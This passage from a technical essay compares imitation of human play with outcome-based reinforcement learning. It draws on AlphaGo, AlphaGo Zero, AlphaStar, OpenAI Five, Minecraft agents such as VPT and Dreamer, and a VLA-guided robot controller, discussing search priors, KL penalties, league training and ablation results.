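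Silver and colleagues later avoided the overfitting without self-play. For the paper on AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games, they also trained a comparison network on the KGS games. It predicted both the human's move and the winner, with the winner given a hundredth of the usual weight in the loss. The network predicted results substantially better than earlier ones had, though its newer design may account for some of the improvement. Still, the human games contained more information about who was winning than the first attempt had extracted.

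### Why the search used the clone

AlphaGo chooses a move by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through many simulations from the current position. At each step, a simulation follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through move $a$, and $P(a)$ is the prior, the probability that a policy network gives the move. $N$ is the number of simulations so far from this position, $n(a)$ is the number of those that took move $a$, and $c$ is a constant, which was 5 in the Fan Hui match. The second term favours moves with a high prior that the search has rarely tried.

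When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averages two evaluations of the position. One comes from the value network, and the other from a playout, in which a small, fast policy, also cloned from human games, finishes the game for both sides. When the search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that its simulations tried most often.

Silver and colleagues tried both the policy cloned from human games and the outcome-trained policy as the source of move priors in AlphaGo's tree search. The clone worked better, even though it loses at least four games in five to the outcome-trained policy. They presume this is because humans choose from a diverse set of promising moves, while outcome training optimises for the single best one. They give no win rates for the search with each prior.

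The formula shows how diversity could help. If two moves have equal evaluations, the search divides its simulations between them roughly in proportion to their priors. Suppose the clone gives move A 60% and move B 20%, while the outcome-trained policy gives them 99% and 0.1%. The search first tries B after about 3 simulations with the clone's priors, compared with about 990 with the other policy's. If B is the better move, the search is much more likely to find it in time with the clone. Without search, the sharper policy can still be the better player, because it has to commit to a move without checking alternatives.

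Spread alone probably isn't the full explanation. AlphaGo applied a softmax temperature of 0.67 to the clone's output, which on the usual definition sharpens the probabilities, turning 60% and 40% into about 65% and 35%. So the search evidently didn't need as much spread as possible. Perhaps the moves humans consider are simply good ones to check, or perhaps the outcome-trained policy had learned lines of play that beat its own earlier versions but fail against an opponent that looks ahead. A useful test would have been to flatten that policy's probabilities and try it again as the prior. The result would matter beyond Go, since robot policies can also lose diversity in outcome training.

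### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo that lacked one or more components. Each version had five seconds per move on a single machine. Versions that didn't use the clone for their priors used a simpler policy based on local patterns of stones.

| Source of the priors | Evaluation of positions | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | Value network and playouts | 2890 |
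| Clone | Playouts only | 2416 |
| Clone | Value network only | 2177 |
| Pattern policy | Value network and playouts | 2077 |
| Pattern policy | Value network only | 1655 |
| Clone, with no search | None | 1517 |
| Pattern policy | Playouts only | 1457 |

The second row is the most informative. That version learned nothing from self-play, since both its clone and its playout policy came from human games. It still rated almost 500 points above Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program in the tournament, rated 1929, and beat it in 98% of their games. Search added about 900 points to the bare clone's rating. Search also used an outcome signal, because every playout ends in a win or a loss, but it used those results to choose the next move and left the policy unchanged.

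Search had improved networks trained to imitate human players before AlphaGo. Maddison and colleagues found that their network with 100,000 playouts per move beat the network alone in 87% of games. Tian and Zhu got 85% with 1,000 playouts per move, using a slower search that paused at every step for the network's suggestions. Both results correspond to a gain of at least 300 Elo points, more than AlphaGo's policy gained from a day of outcome training.

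Adding the value network, the one component that depended on outcome training, raised AlphaGo's rating from 2416 to 2890 on one machine. Fan Hui was rated 2908, so AlphaGo's expected win rate against him was about 6% without the value network and about 47% with it. The version that beat him ran on many machines and was rated 3140. Without outcome training, AlphaGo would probably have been the best Go program in the world but still have lost the match.

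Each part's measured contribution depends on which other parts are present. The value network adds 474 points to a search that already has playouts and the clone, but 660 to the clone on its own, because the second figure also includes the gain from adding search. Replacing the clone with the pattern policy lowers the full program's rating by 813 points, more than removing the value network does. This drop doesn't measure the total contribution of human data, because the playout policy was still a clone and the value network's training games began with the clone's moves.

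The tournament did not include the outcome-trained policy. Adding 240 points to the bare clone's rating of 1517 would put the outcome-trained policy near 1760, still below Crazy Stone. These ratings are approximate. The bare clone's 219-point lead over Pachi implies a 78% win rate, but it won 55% of their games.

The games AlphaGo started at a disadvantage are the closest to a test of whether it could recover from a bad position. When Crazy Stone received four free moves, the full program won 77% of games, the version without the value network won 53%, and the cloned policy without search won none. Both search and the value network therefore helped AlphaGo recover. But a stronger player does better from any starting position, and the human demonstrations also included large deficits, since 35% of them were handicap games.

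### Move 37

In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 was so unconventional that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. It proved decisive about a hundred moves later. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) presents the move as showing that the program could go beyond mimicking human experts and find entirely new strategies.

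Just after the match, Google put the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000. This is presumably the clone's estimate, since the clone is the part of AlphaGo that predicts human moves, but Google said only that the figure was based on its data. The probability is very low even for a bad move. After 36 moves, about 325 points were empty, so a player choosing among them at random would have picked this one about 30 times as often.

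The search chose the move despite that prior. A low prior delays the discovery of a good move, but a small, consistent advantage in the evaluations can then overcome it. Suppose a search with the settings from the Fan Hui match runs 100,000 simulations, and the unusual move has a prior of 1 in 10,000 while a conventional rival has a prior of 30%. If the two moves looked equally good, the search would first try the unusual one after about 3,000 simulations and then largely ignore it. But the unusual move would get half of all the simulations if its average evaluation were only about 0.01 higher on the scale from −1 to +1, which is half a percentage point of winning chance.

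The source of the better evaluation is less certain. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) reasons that it must have come from the value network, which had learned the move's worth in self-play, because the playout policy had learned from human games. This is plausible but unproven. A policy that plays like a human can still win from a position humans rarely reach, so the playouts may have favoured the move too. Looking ahead at Lee's possible replies may also have raised its evaluation. Bailey adds that a new training run might never have explored such moves, in which case the value network wouldn't have learned how good they were.

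Bailey worked from the published design, but the version that played Lee had a different value network. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, it learned from fast games that AlphaGo itself played, whereas the 2015 network had learned from games played by the policy network alone. DeepMind repeated this procedure several times and also made both networks larger. The new version was rated 3739, compared with 3144 for the one that beat Fan Hui, though the larger networks, longer training and faster hardware all contributed to the gain. If the value network did favour move 37, it probably learned to do so from games played with search. Training on those games is also outcome training, but of a different kind from the single day of REINFORCE.

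Hassabis is therefore right that AlphaGo went beyond imitation, because it played a move that the network trained to imitate human players would almost never have chosen. That doesn't mean the move was beyond human players. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 probability for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only defeat of the match.

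## AlphaStar: outcome training held close to human play

In 2019, DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and penalised its policy throughout outcome training for departing from the clone. AlphaGo had no such penalty, so its policy could move as far from its clone as helped it win. AlphaStar also uses no search, so its results reflect the policy itself, whereas AlphaGo's match results also depended on search.

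The clone ranked above 84% of human players and the final version above 99.8%. But when DeepMind's researchers repeated the training on a smaller scale with parts removed, outcome training alone barely improved on the clone. Most of the gain appeared only when they also kept the policy close to human play.

### Why random exploration fails in StarCraft

Two players each begin with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, construct buildings, train armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. The game runs in real time, and players see enemy units only near their own. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies.

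Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, estimate that the agent has about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step, compared with about 250 in a typical Go position. An action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before the next decision. A game lasts around ten minutes and involves thousands of these actions, and the agent learns whether it won only at the end.

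The AlphaStar paper uses aircraft to illustrate why naive exploration fails. A policy that already fights well with ground units will use aircraft badly at first and lose more often. Suppose it wins 50% of games with ground units, 30% with clumsy use of aircraft and 70% with skilled use. Each early experiment with aircraft then has an advantage of about −0.2, so outcome training makes the policy give them up long before it could reach 70%. To discover skilled use by luck, the policy would have to stumble on a precise sequence of thousands of steps that builds the aircraft and uses them well. Human players have already been through the clumsy stage, so the policy can learn skilled use from their games.

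Strategies also beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against its latest version can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor every time without getting better. In its announcement *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind wrote that a system without some prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies, even if it trained against diverse opponents.

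### Copying nearly a million games

Vinyals and colleagues trained the clone on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% (rated above 3,500) on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service. Further training on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200 raised the clone's win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96% when both sides played Protoss.

The three clones, one per race, had an average Battle.net rating of 3,699, above 84% of players. This is strong for programs trained only by imitation, but it is close to the minimum rating for players in the dataset and about 2,500 points below the experts whose wins the clones were trained on last. Compounding error is a natural explanation for the shortfall, though the network may also have been unable to represent everything that experts do.

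Vinyals and colleagues say their main goal in training the clone was a diverse policy, and it could build every unit in the game.

### A league of opponents

Outcome training gave a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for long games. During training, the value function that predicted the result received the opponent's hidden units as input, but the policy did not. This made the value estimates less noisy. In a test against fixed opponents, the trained agent won 82% of games on average when its value function had been given this information and 22% when it had not.

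To avoid cycles, Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents together in a league, all starting from the clones. They wanted to make the three main agents, one per race, strong. The other nine were exploiters, trained to expose weaknesses. Three of these were trained mainly to beat the current main agents, and six to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. The researchers regularly saved frozen copies of all twelve as further opponents, and by the end the league had produced almost 900 players.

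A main agent played 35% of its games against current main agents and half against past players, with the hardest opponents coming up most often. If the agent beats opponent $B$ with probability $x_B$, the chance of drawing $B$ is proportional to

$$(1 - x_B)^p$$

where $p$ sets how strongly to favour hard opponents. With $p = 1$ and three opponents that the agent beats 95%, 70% and 40% of the time, it meets them in about 5%, 32% and 63% of these games. The remaining 15% went to past exploiters and to earlier main agents that it had forgotten how to beat.

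Exploiters did not need to be good all-round players. Many restarted from the clone after joining the league, so the human data kept providing starting points throughout training. The main agents largely escaped rock-paper-scissors cycles. Across the whole league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. However, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the three agent types add significantly to the computation required.

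### Two ties to human play

The first tie was the KL penalty, which held the policy near the clone throughout training.

The second was a strategy statistic, $z$, which summarises how a person played a particular game. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. In some training games, a main agent received a $z$ drawn at random from the human data and earned extra reward for following it. Part of this reward depended on the edit distance between the agent's build order and the human's, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. In other games the agent chose its own strategy, as it did later against people.

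The reward for following $z$ measures resemblance to a human game, not the outcome. It can still help an agent learn to use aircraft well. If $z$ comes from a game with aircraft, the agent earns reward for building them even while it still loses with them, so it keeps practising. The KL penalty helps in a similar way, because it grows when the agent stops doing something that people do fairly often.

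### How far the ratings rose

After 44 days of league training, AlphaStar reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three were at Grandmaster level, the top league. Vinyals and colleagues use Battle.net's own model to convert ratings into win probabilities. A player rated $r_1$ beats a player rated $r_2$ with probability of about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{568}\right)$$

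where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 568 points therefore means winning about 84% of games. AlphaStar's average final rating was 6,053, or 2,354 points above the clone's, and at that gap the clone would win about one game in 60,000. Nobody has checked the model at such an extreme, but the gain is clearly enormous. An 80% win rate, which is what AlphaGo's policy achieved against its clone after a day of outcome training, corresponds to only about 480 points on this scale.

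AlphaStar was still rated below the top professionals. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who advised DeepMind and is a co-author of the paper, had an average rating of 6,336 over his latest 200 games. By the rating formula, the Protoss agent would beat him about 46% of the time and the Zerg agent about 19%. According to Vinyals (2019), in *Reporting Summary*, Blizzard (the game's maker) and professional players advised that 60 games per race would be enough to estimate a rating to within 50 points, and AlphaStar played 90 after the start of outcome training.

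Speed doesn't explain the gain. DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, and it took fewer actions per minute on average than its human opponents. In the smaller experiments, loosening the limit lowered the agent's rating. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the agent may then have refined fast unit control instead of learning varied strategies.

### What the human data contributed

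To find out which parts of AlphaStar mattered, Vinyals and colleagues did shortened training runs on one map, with Protoss on both sides and main agents only. Each run lasted $10^{10}$ steps, which would take a little over two days at the full system's processing speed, compared with 44 days for the full training. They rated the resulting agents on an internal Elo scale, where a bot that never acts scores 0, the built-in Very Easy bot 418 and the Elite bot 603.

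| Training | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome training with no human data | 149 | |
| Clone alone | 936 | 787 |
| Outcome training started from the clone | 1020 | 84 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1400 | 380 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and $z$ | 1540 | 140 |

Without human data, the agent ended up well below the Very Easy bot. Starting from the clone instead raised its rating by 871 points. Without the ties to human play, outcome training added only 84 points to the clone's rating, which means beating the clone about 58% of the time on the paper's approximate formula for this scale (the same as before, with 400 in place of 568). Adding both ties, which held the agent near human play, increased its lead over the clone by 520 points to 604, or a win rate of about 93%.

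(The ratings are rough. They imply that the clone beats the Elite bot 80% of the time, whereas its measured win rate was 87% even before the extra training on expert wins.)

The most likely reason for the small gain is that the unrestrained policy narrowed to fewer strategies. DeepMind explains that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so reinforcement learning concentrates on them. The neglected strategies then look worse and worse because the agent no longer plays them well. In self-play the opponents narrow too, since they are copies of the same agent. An agent can become very good at beating the strategy it plays most and still lose to others. The opponents that Vinyals and colleagues used for rating included agents trained to follow 17 different strategies. If this explanation is right, the penalty worked partly by keeping the practice opponents varied.

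Another experiment in the same series fits this account. Pure self-play reached a rating of 1519, close to the 1540 for the mix of self-play and past opponents. But its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mix. All these runs had the penalty and $z$, so these ties to human play alone evidently did not stop forgetting.

Outcome training might still be able to improve a StarCraft clone without such ties. The runs were short, so an unrestrained policy may not have had time to improve. The runs also had no exploiters, which are another source of variety. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the best version in the table raised its rating from 1540 to 1824, but Vinyals and colleagues don't report a run with exploiters and no penalty. They didn't try $z$ without the penalty either, so the 140 points measure what $z$ adds to a policy already close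 to the clone.

An agent can stay near a clone and become much better than it because small changes to each action add up over a long game, as with the blunders in Go. Suppose the clone makes a losing mistake in 1% of its actions, and outcome training cuts this to 0.1%. The KL divergence between the two policies is then only about 0.007 per action. But over 1,000 actions, the clone avoids every such mistake in about one game in 23,000, while the trained policy does so in 37% of games. A penalty that strongly discourages the agent from abandoning a whole strategy can therefore leave it plenty of room to play that strategy well.

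The penalty also affected AlphaStar's style. The interface let it select units anywhere on the map, which people can do only in a limited way. AlphaStar did not seem to exploit this ability, and Vinyals and colleagues credit the human data for that.

### Learning from wins without playing

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) later tested whether the game results in human recordings could improve a clone that played no new games during training. All the training methods used a fixed dataset of about 1.4 million human games. This is offline reinforcement learning, which uses rewards only from past recordings.

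Their simplest successful method starts from a clone and trains a value function to predict who will win from each recorded position, assuming the players continue as people do. It then updates the policy according to the advantage of each recorded action. They applied this update only to the type of action and the delay before the next action, and left details such as which units to select to the clone.

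On a rating scale where the strongest built-in bot that plays by the rules scores 1,000, plain cloning reached 1,380 and cloning with further training on expert wins reached 1,485. Three offline methods scored between 1,548 and 1,578, and the best of them also used search while playing. These agents won at least 90% of games against an older AlphaStar clone, but that comparison favors them because the older clone had no extra training on expert wins. They scored only 63 to 93 points higher than the newer clone that had this training.

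The project also helps answer a question AlphaGo left open, whether outcome training merely makes a policy steadier. Mathieu and colleagues sharpened their agents' action probabilities during play, without further training. The plain clone's win rate against the built-in bot rose from 84% to 88%, and the win rate of the agent trained with the simplest offline method rose from 93% to 98%. Steadier play therefore accounts for some of the improvement, but the outcome-trained agent still won more often when both agents' probabilities were sharpened.

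The agent again had to stay close to human play. When Mathieu and colleagues let the value function keep learning along with the new policy, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the policy drifted away from the recorded players. Fixing the value function at its estimate for human play prevented this. Using search to generate training targets made the policy collapse onto a few actions whose value it overestimated. Many standard offline methods did no better than cloning, and one group of them never beat the built-in bot. An agent that can't play new games can't learn that an unfamiliar action is bad, so it doesn't correct its overestimates.

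AlphaStar's final version scored 2,968 on the same scale, nearly 1,400 points above the best offline agent. Part of that gap is due to several orders of magnitude more computation, and AlphaStar also had a separate network for each race. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the data view if the proposed remedy is more recordings of the same kind. A clone trained on a tenth of the games did almost as well as one trained on all of them. Restricting the data to players rated above 6,000 cut the clone's win rate from 84% to 65% because so few games remained. These experiments did not test corrective demonstrations.

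### When the clone is weak

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar with far less computation. They trained an agent to play Zerg against Zerg on one map, generating games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. A scaled-down copy of DeepMind's league improved steadily but kept converging on one of two early attacks within a few days, even with the KL penalty and $z$. These ties to human play therefore did not guarantee varied strategies at a smaller scale.

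To address the lack of variety, they trained six additional clones, each on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy, and started exploiters from them. They also wrote some rules by hand, such as which building to construct after seeing enemy aircraft.

Han and colleagues had a weaker clone than DeepMind's, one that lost games to mid-ranked players. They concluded that using the KL penalty to always hold the main agent near this fixed clone prevented efficient improvement. For the last 15 days of a 57-day run, they added a penalty that kept the agent near its own version from about 12 hours earlier, so the reference point moved as the agent improved. This penalty applied only in the first four minutes of each game. The agent then improved markedly faster, and the new penalty also did better in a separate seven-day comparison.

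The finished agent won 35 games and lost one against four players from the top two leagues, Master and Grandmaster. The record is less impressive than it looks because the two Master players normally play other races and the agent could see the map without moving a camera. Still, it supports the interpretation of DeepMind's result that keeping an agent close to human play helps when the clone is good enough to be worth staying near, and may hold the agent back when it isn't.

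### Opponents who learned its habits

AlphaStar earned its ratings in anonymous games against people who didn't know they were playing it. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". The closest they came to testing this was to play the main agents against a set of agents trained to follow particular human strategies, which the main agents had not met in the league. The main agents did better against these opponents as training went on, but the opponents, unlike people, don't study a player between games.

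The evidence of what happened when people got that chance comes mostly from exhibition games and replays. In December 2018 an early version beat two professionals, Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, by 10 games to 0. The Escapist observed that the players never faced the same agent twice, so they could spot a weakness but not use it in a rematch. A month later Komincz beat another version. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) gives that agent's estimated rating as over 7,000 and credits his win to careful scouting and an army suited to beating the one type of unit the agent relied on.

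That loss has other possible explanations. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that the losing agent had to control a camera for the first time and had trained for only half as long as the agents that had beaten Komincz. He suspects that these handicaps mattered more than any flaw Komincz found. But he also looked at later online games that players attributed to AlphaStar, and found that it trapped itself in its base with its own buildings. It also failed to recover at the level of strategy, because it kept using tactics that were failing.

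Players discussing the 2019 blog post *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress* gave similar examples. One described a Terran agent that had learned to put a row of buildings in front of its base and raise them when attacked, as people do to keep enemies out. But it left gaps in the row and raised the buildings after the enemy had run past. Outcome training had not turned the parts it copied into a working defence.

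In the same discussion, a commenter reports that AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, 4–1 at an exhibition in late 2019. Another says that a streamer at the same event won 7 of 10 games against AlphaStar and had largely figured out how to beat it by the end. The streamer's record is weak evidence by itself, because an equally strong player would win at least 7 of 10 games about 17% of the time. But it is consistent with the view of Dave Churchill, an AI researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* (2019), that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before.

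The post's author attributes these weaknesses to the opponents AlphaStar trained against. The league's Zerg agents had settled on early attacks, so its Terran and Protoss agents never had to prepare for a Zerg player who survives into the late game. Han and colleagues' analysis of AlphaStar's published games offers some support, since AlphaStar built essentially only four types of unit when playing Zerg against Zerg. The one game it lost to Serral is also consistent with this explanation. Playing Terran, AlphaStar built units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack and kept building them as Serral's late-game army destroyed them.

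## Can outcome training do without demonstrations?

AlphaStar's short training run without human data produced an agent weaker than the game's Very Easy bot. This is evidence against the view that demonstrations are only a shortcut, which enough practice can replace. But several other agents have matched or beaten the best human players without copying anyone. The difference seems to come mainly from the tasks, since only some make it easy to practice a lot and reward an agent while it is still a beginner.

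### AlphaGo Zero imitates its own search

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues published in October 2017, learned Go without human games. It still learned by imitation, but it imitated a search instead of a person.

A single network takes a position and outputs a probability $p(a)$ for each move and a value $v$, its prediction of who will win. The network starts with random weights and plays both sides of every game. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search yields its own probability $\pi(a)$ for each move, which rises with the number of simulations that went through that move. Once the game has a result $z$ (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to reduce

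$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term is the behaviour cloning loss, with the search in the demonstrator's place. Suppose the network gives move A 60% and move B 20%, but B leads to better positions, so 1,200 simulations go through B and only 400 through A. Training then pulls the network towards 75% for B and 25% for A. The next search starts from a better network and so finds better moves again. The imitation ceiling doesn't apply here, because the demonstrator improves along with the policy.

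Go also avoids the zero-reward problem. Even a game between two random players has a winner, so half of the first results are wins. The program can score any finished position exactly from the rules.

Silver and colleagues compared this with a network of the same design that learned from the human games on KGS. On professional games that neither network had trained on, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves and the self-play network 49.0%. Yet the self-play program beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training, so the comparison directly shows the teaching view's distinction between predicting moves and winning games. The self-play network also predicted the winners of those professional games better, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

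After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A new network design may explain much of this improvement, which weakens the result as evidence against human data. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same self-play games, the new one was around 1,200 Elo points stronger. The final version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was 1,446 points stronger than the Lee Sedol version.

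A better test is AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero but started from a network trained to imitate human players. Its rating was 4,858, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, and it lost their match by 89 games to 11. Master also kept some hand-designed inputs and the older playouts, so starting from human play may not explain the gap. Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so if human data limited its strength, the limit was far above human level.

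Training without human demonstrations changed what AlphaGo Zero learned. It rediscovered standard corner sequences from professional play and later preferred variations that professionals hadn't known. But it learned ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

### OpenAI Five had detailed rewards instead

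In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes compete to destroy a building in each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes about 20,000 decisions. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the game, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them, or 99.0% excluding games that people abandoned.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it from random play, with 80% of games against its current version and 20% against older ones. They did not clone any human games. Human knowledge entered in other ways, though. The program handled 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules bought items and chose which abilities to improve. (During training, the researchers varied the purchases at random, using statistics on what people buy.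 This was their only use of human game data.)

The team also built knowledge of the game into the reward. Winning earned each hero 5 points, but collecting 1,000 units of gold earned 6, before adjustments for elapsed game time and the other team's rewards. A hero lost 0.15 points for every second in the wrong part of the map. The team chose these rewards because players generally agree that they reflect good play. Much of the training signal therefore didn't depend on how the game ended, so OpenAI Five's training wasn't purely outcome-based.

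A smaller experiment comes closer, rewarding the agent only for winning or losing. The agent learned much more slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where a random player scores 0, a scripted bot that beats beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. So in Dota 2, unlike in AlphaStar's short run, wins and losses alone were enough for the agent to start learning. The simplified rules and scripted purchases probably helped.

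Berner and colleagues ran into the problem that AlphaStar's researchers described with aircraft. When they gave the agent control of an action that a script had handled, the agent sometimes quickly learned never to use that action. They responded by introducing new actions in only a small share of games at first.

OpenAI Five also learned, without human demonstrations, some ways to recover when it was losing. Early versions looked for big team fights and could not recover once they fell behind. Later versions avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind.

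The project offers some evidence that a poor starting point can hold an agent back. Over ten months, the researchers changed the game version, the network or the inputs more than twenty times, and each time continued training the existing agent. They then trained a second agent from scratch on the final setup. This took two months and a fifth of the computation, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against the original. However, the original agent always continued from its own earlier versions, and a clone of good human players might have been a better starting point.

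### Minecraft with and without human data

In Minecraft, a beginner has no equally weak opponent to beat half the time. Players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and make tools. Getting a diamond takes experienced players about 20 minutes and many steps, including gathering wood and making a wooden pickaxe, then a stone one, then an iron one. Three projects have trained agents to get diamonds, using very different amounts of human data.

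Baker, Akkaya and colleagues used the most demonstrations, in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). Online video of Minecraft is plentiful but doesn't record which keys the player pressed. The researchers paid people to play while software logged their actions, then trained a network on about 2,000 hours of these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than choosing an action, because the later frames show the action's result. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. The researchers used it to label 70,000 hours of video, then trained a policy to imitate the labeled actions.

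In an hour of play, the clone made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, an early item, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Further cloning on videos of the first few minutes of play made it better at the early steps. Baker and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The final agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%.

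When the same reinforcement learning started from a random policy, the agent earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. The agent used a mouse and keyboard and acted 20 times a second, so cutting one log meant holding the attack button for 60 actions in a row. A random policy that presses the button half the time would do this about once in $10^{18}$ tries.

The results also depended heavily on which clone reinforcement learning started from. Without the extra cloning on early play, the agent learned to make furnaces but never to smelt iron. The videos contained smelting, but the clone probably did it too rarely for reward to reinforce it.

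Without the KL penalty, the agent got no further than the crafting table, one of the first items. The clone probably had some ability to make later items but lost it while practicing on logs and planks, before it got far enough to earn any reward for using it. In AlphaStar, the penalty may have helped by preserving a variety of strategies, whereas here it preserved skills the agent hadn't yet had a chance to use.

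*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft with no human data. The agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and what reward will follow. It plays the real game to collect experience but improves its policy on short sequences that the world model generates, so one real episode can supply a lot of practice. Each agent was trained on one GPU, and all of them found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of game time.

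This is consistent with VPT's failure from a random start, because DreamerV3 had simpler controls. In particular, it didn't have to hold a button down for as long to break a block. Other reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison also reached the iron pickaxe without human data, though none found a diamond. The simpler controls therefore probably explain why DreamerV3 could make initial progress, and the world model helps explain why it got further than the others. Both projects also rewarded items along the way, so neither shows that an agent could learn to find diamonds from a single reward at the end.

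Dreamer 4 returned to mouse and keyboard controls, and learned from human data without practising in the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a world model on 2,541 hours of the recordings collected for VPT. They cloned a policy from the same data, then improved it by reinforcement learning entirely inside the world model, with a KL penalty for diverging from the clone. The agent was tested in 1,000 episodes of an hour each, following a fixed sequence of subtasks. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%, which is only about seven episodes, so the diamond rate is very uncertain.

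A clone built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes, compared with 29% for Dreamer 4. Outcome training accounts for only part of this difference, since Dreamer 4's own clone was already better than the Gemma one. Reinforcement learning in the world model improved on Dreamer 4's clone in both success rate and speed, and the advantage over cloned agents was larger for harder items.

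| Agent | Human play cloned | Practice in the real game | Controls | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 70,000 hours of video | About 200,000 hours | Mouse and keyboard | Almost 20% of 10-minute episodes |
| DreamerV3 | None | About 1,400 hours | Simplified | Found at least once by every trained agent |
| Dreamer 4 | Up to 2,541 hours | None | Mouse and keyboard | 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |

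The diamond figures aren't directly comparable, because an agent that finds one diamond during training may still fail in most episodes. But they suggest that human data and practice can partly replace each other. Dreamer 4 needed no practice in the game because people had already explored it, and its world model learned the rules from their recordings. The model's memory covers less than ten seconds, and inventory items in its simulation sometimes change for no reason.

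### A robot teacher that switches off

Demonstrations can also guide early practice and then drop out. Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, trained a small robot controller from scratch with PPO in simulation. In early training, a VLA model watched some of the rollouts and suggested movements. The VLA model never controlled the robot. An extra loss pushed the controller to move in the suggested direction but left it free to choose how far:

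$$1 - \cos(\text{controller's movement}, \text{suggested movement}).$$

If the suggestion is to move one centimetre to the left, moving five centimetres to the left incurs no penalty, while moving straight up incurs a penalty of 1. Once rewards were clearly rising, the researchers switched the VLA model off permanently.

The experiments covered nine versions of simple tasks such as lifting, pushing and placing objects, and measured success after a fixed amount of practice. The guided controller succeeded 78% of the time on average, compared with 34% for plain PPO and 35% for a controller trained to match the suggested distance as well as the direction. The teacher succeeded only about 40% of the time, so copying it too closely probably did harm. In 20 trials per task on a real robot, the guided controller lifted a cube 70% of the time, compared with 47% for the VLA model, and placed objects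 80% of the time, compared with 40%.

The gains varied by task. On two task versions that PPO could already learn, PPO was slightly ahead when measured. This fits the earlier finding that a warm-up on 140 demonstrations made a VLA model learn faster without improving its final performance. But on a pick-and-place task with a less helpful reward, PPO never succeeded within its training budget, while the guided controller averaged 66% success, with very large differences between runs. A guide can therefore do more than speed up learning when the agent would otherwise never find the reward.

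Moroncelli and colleagues also report that even teachers with a 10% success rate sped up learning, and conclude that the teacher's skill isn't critical. Their own results on longer tasks qualify that conclusion. With guidance left on throughout, average success on those tasks was 40% with the better teacher, 8% with the weaker one and 0% without a teacher.

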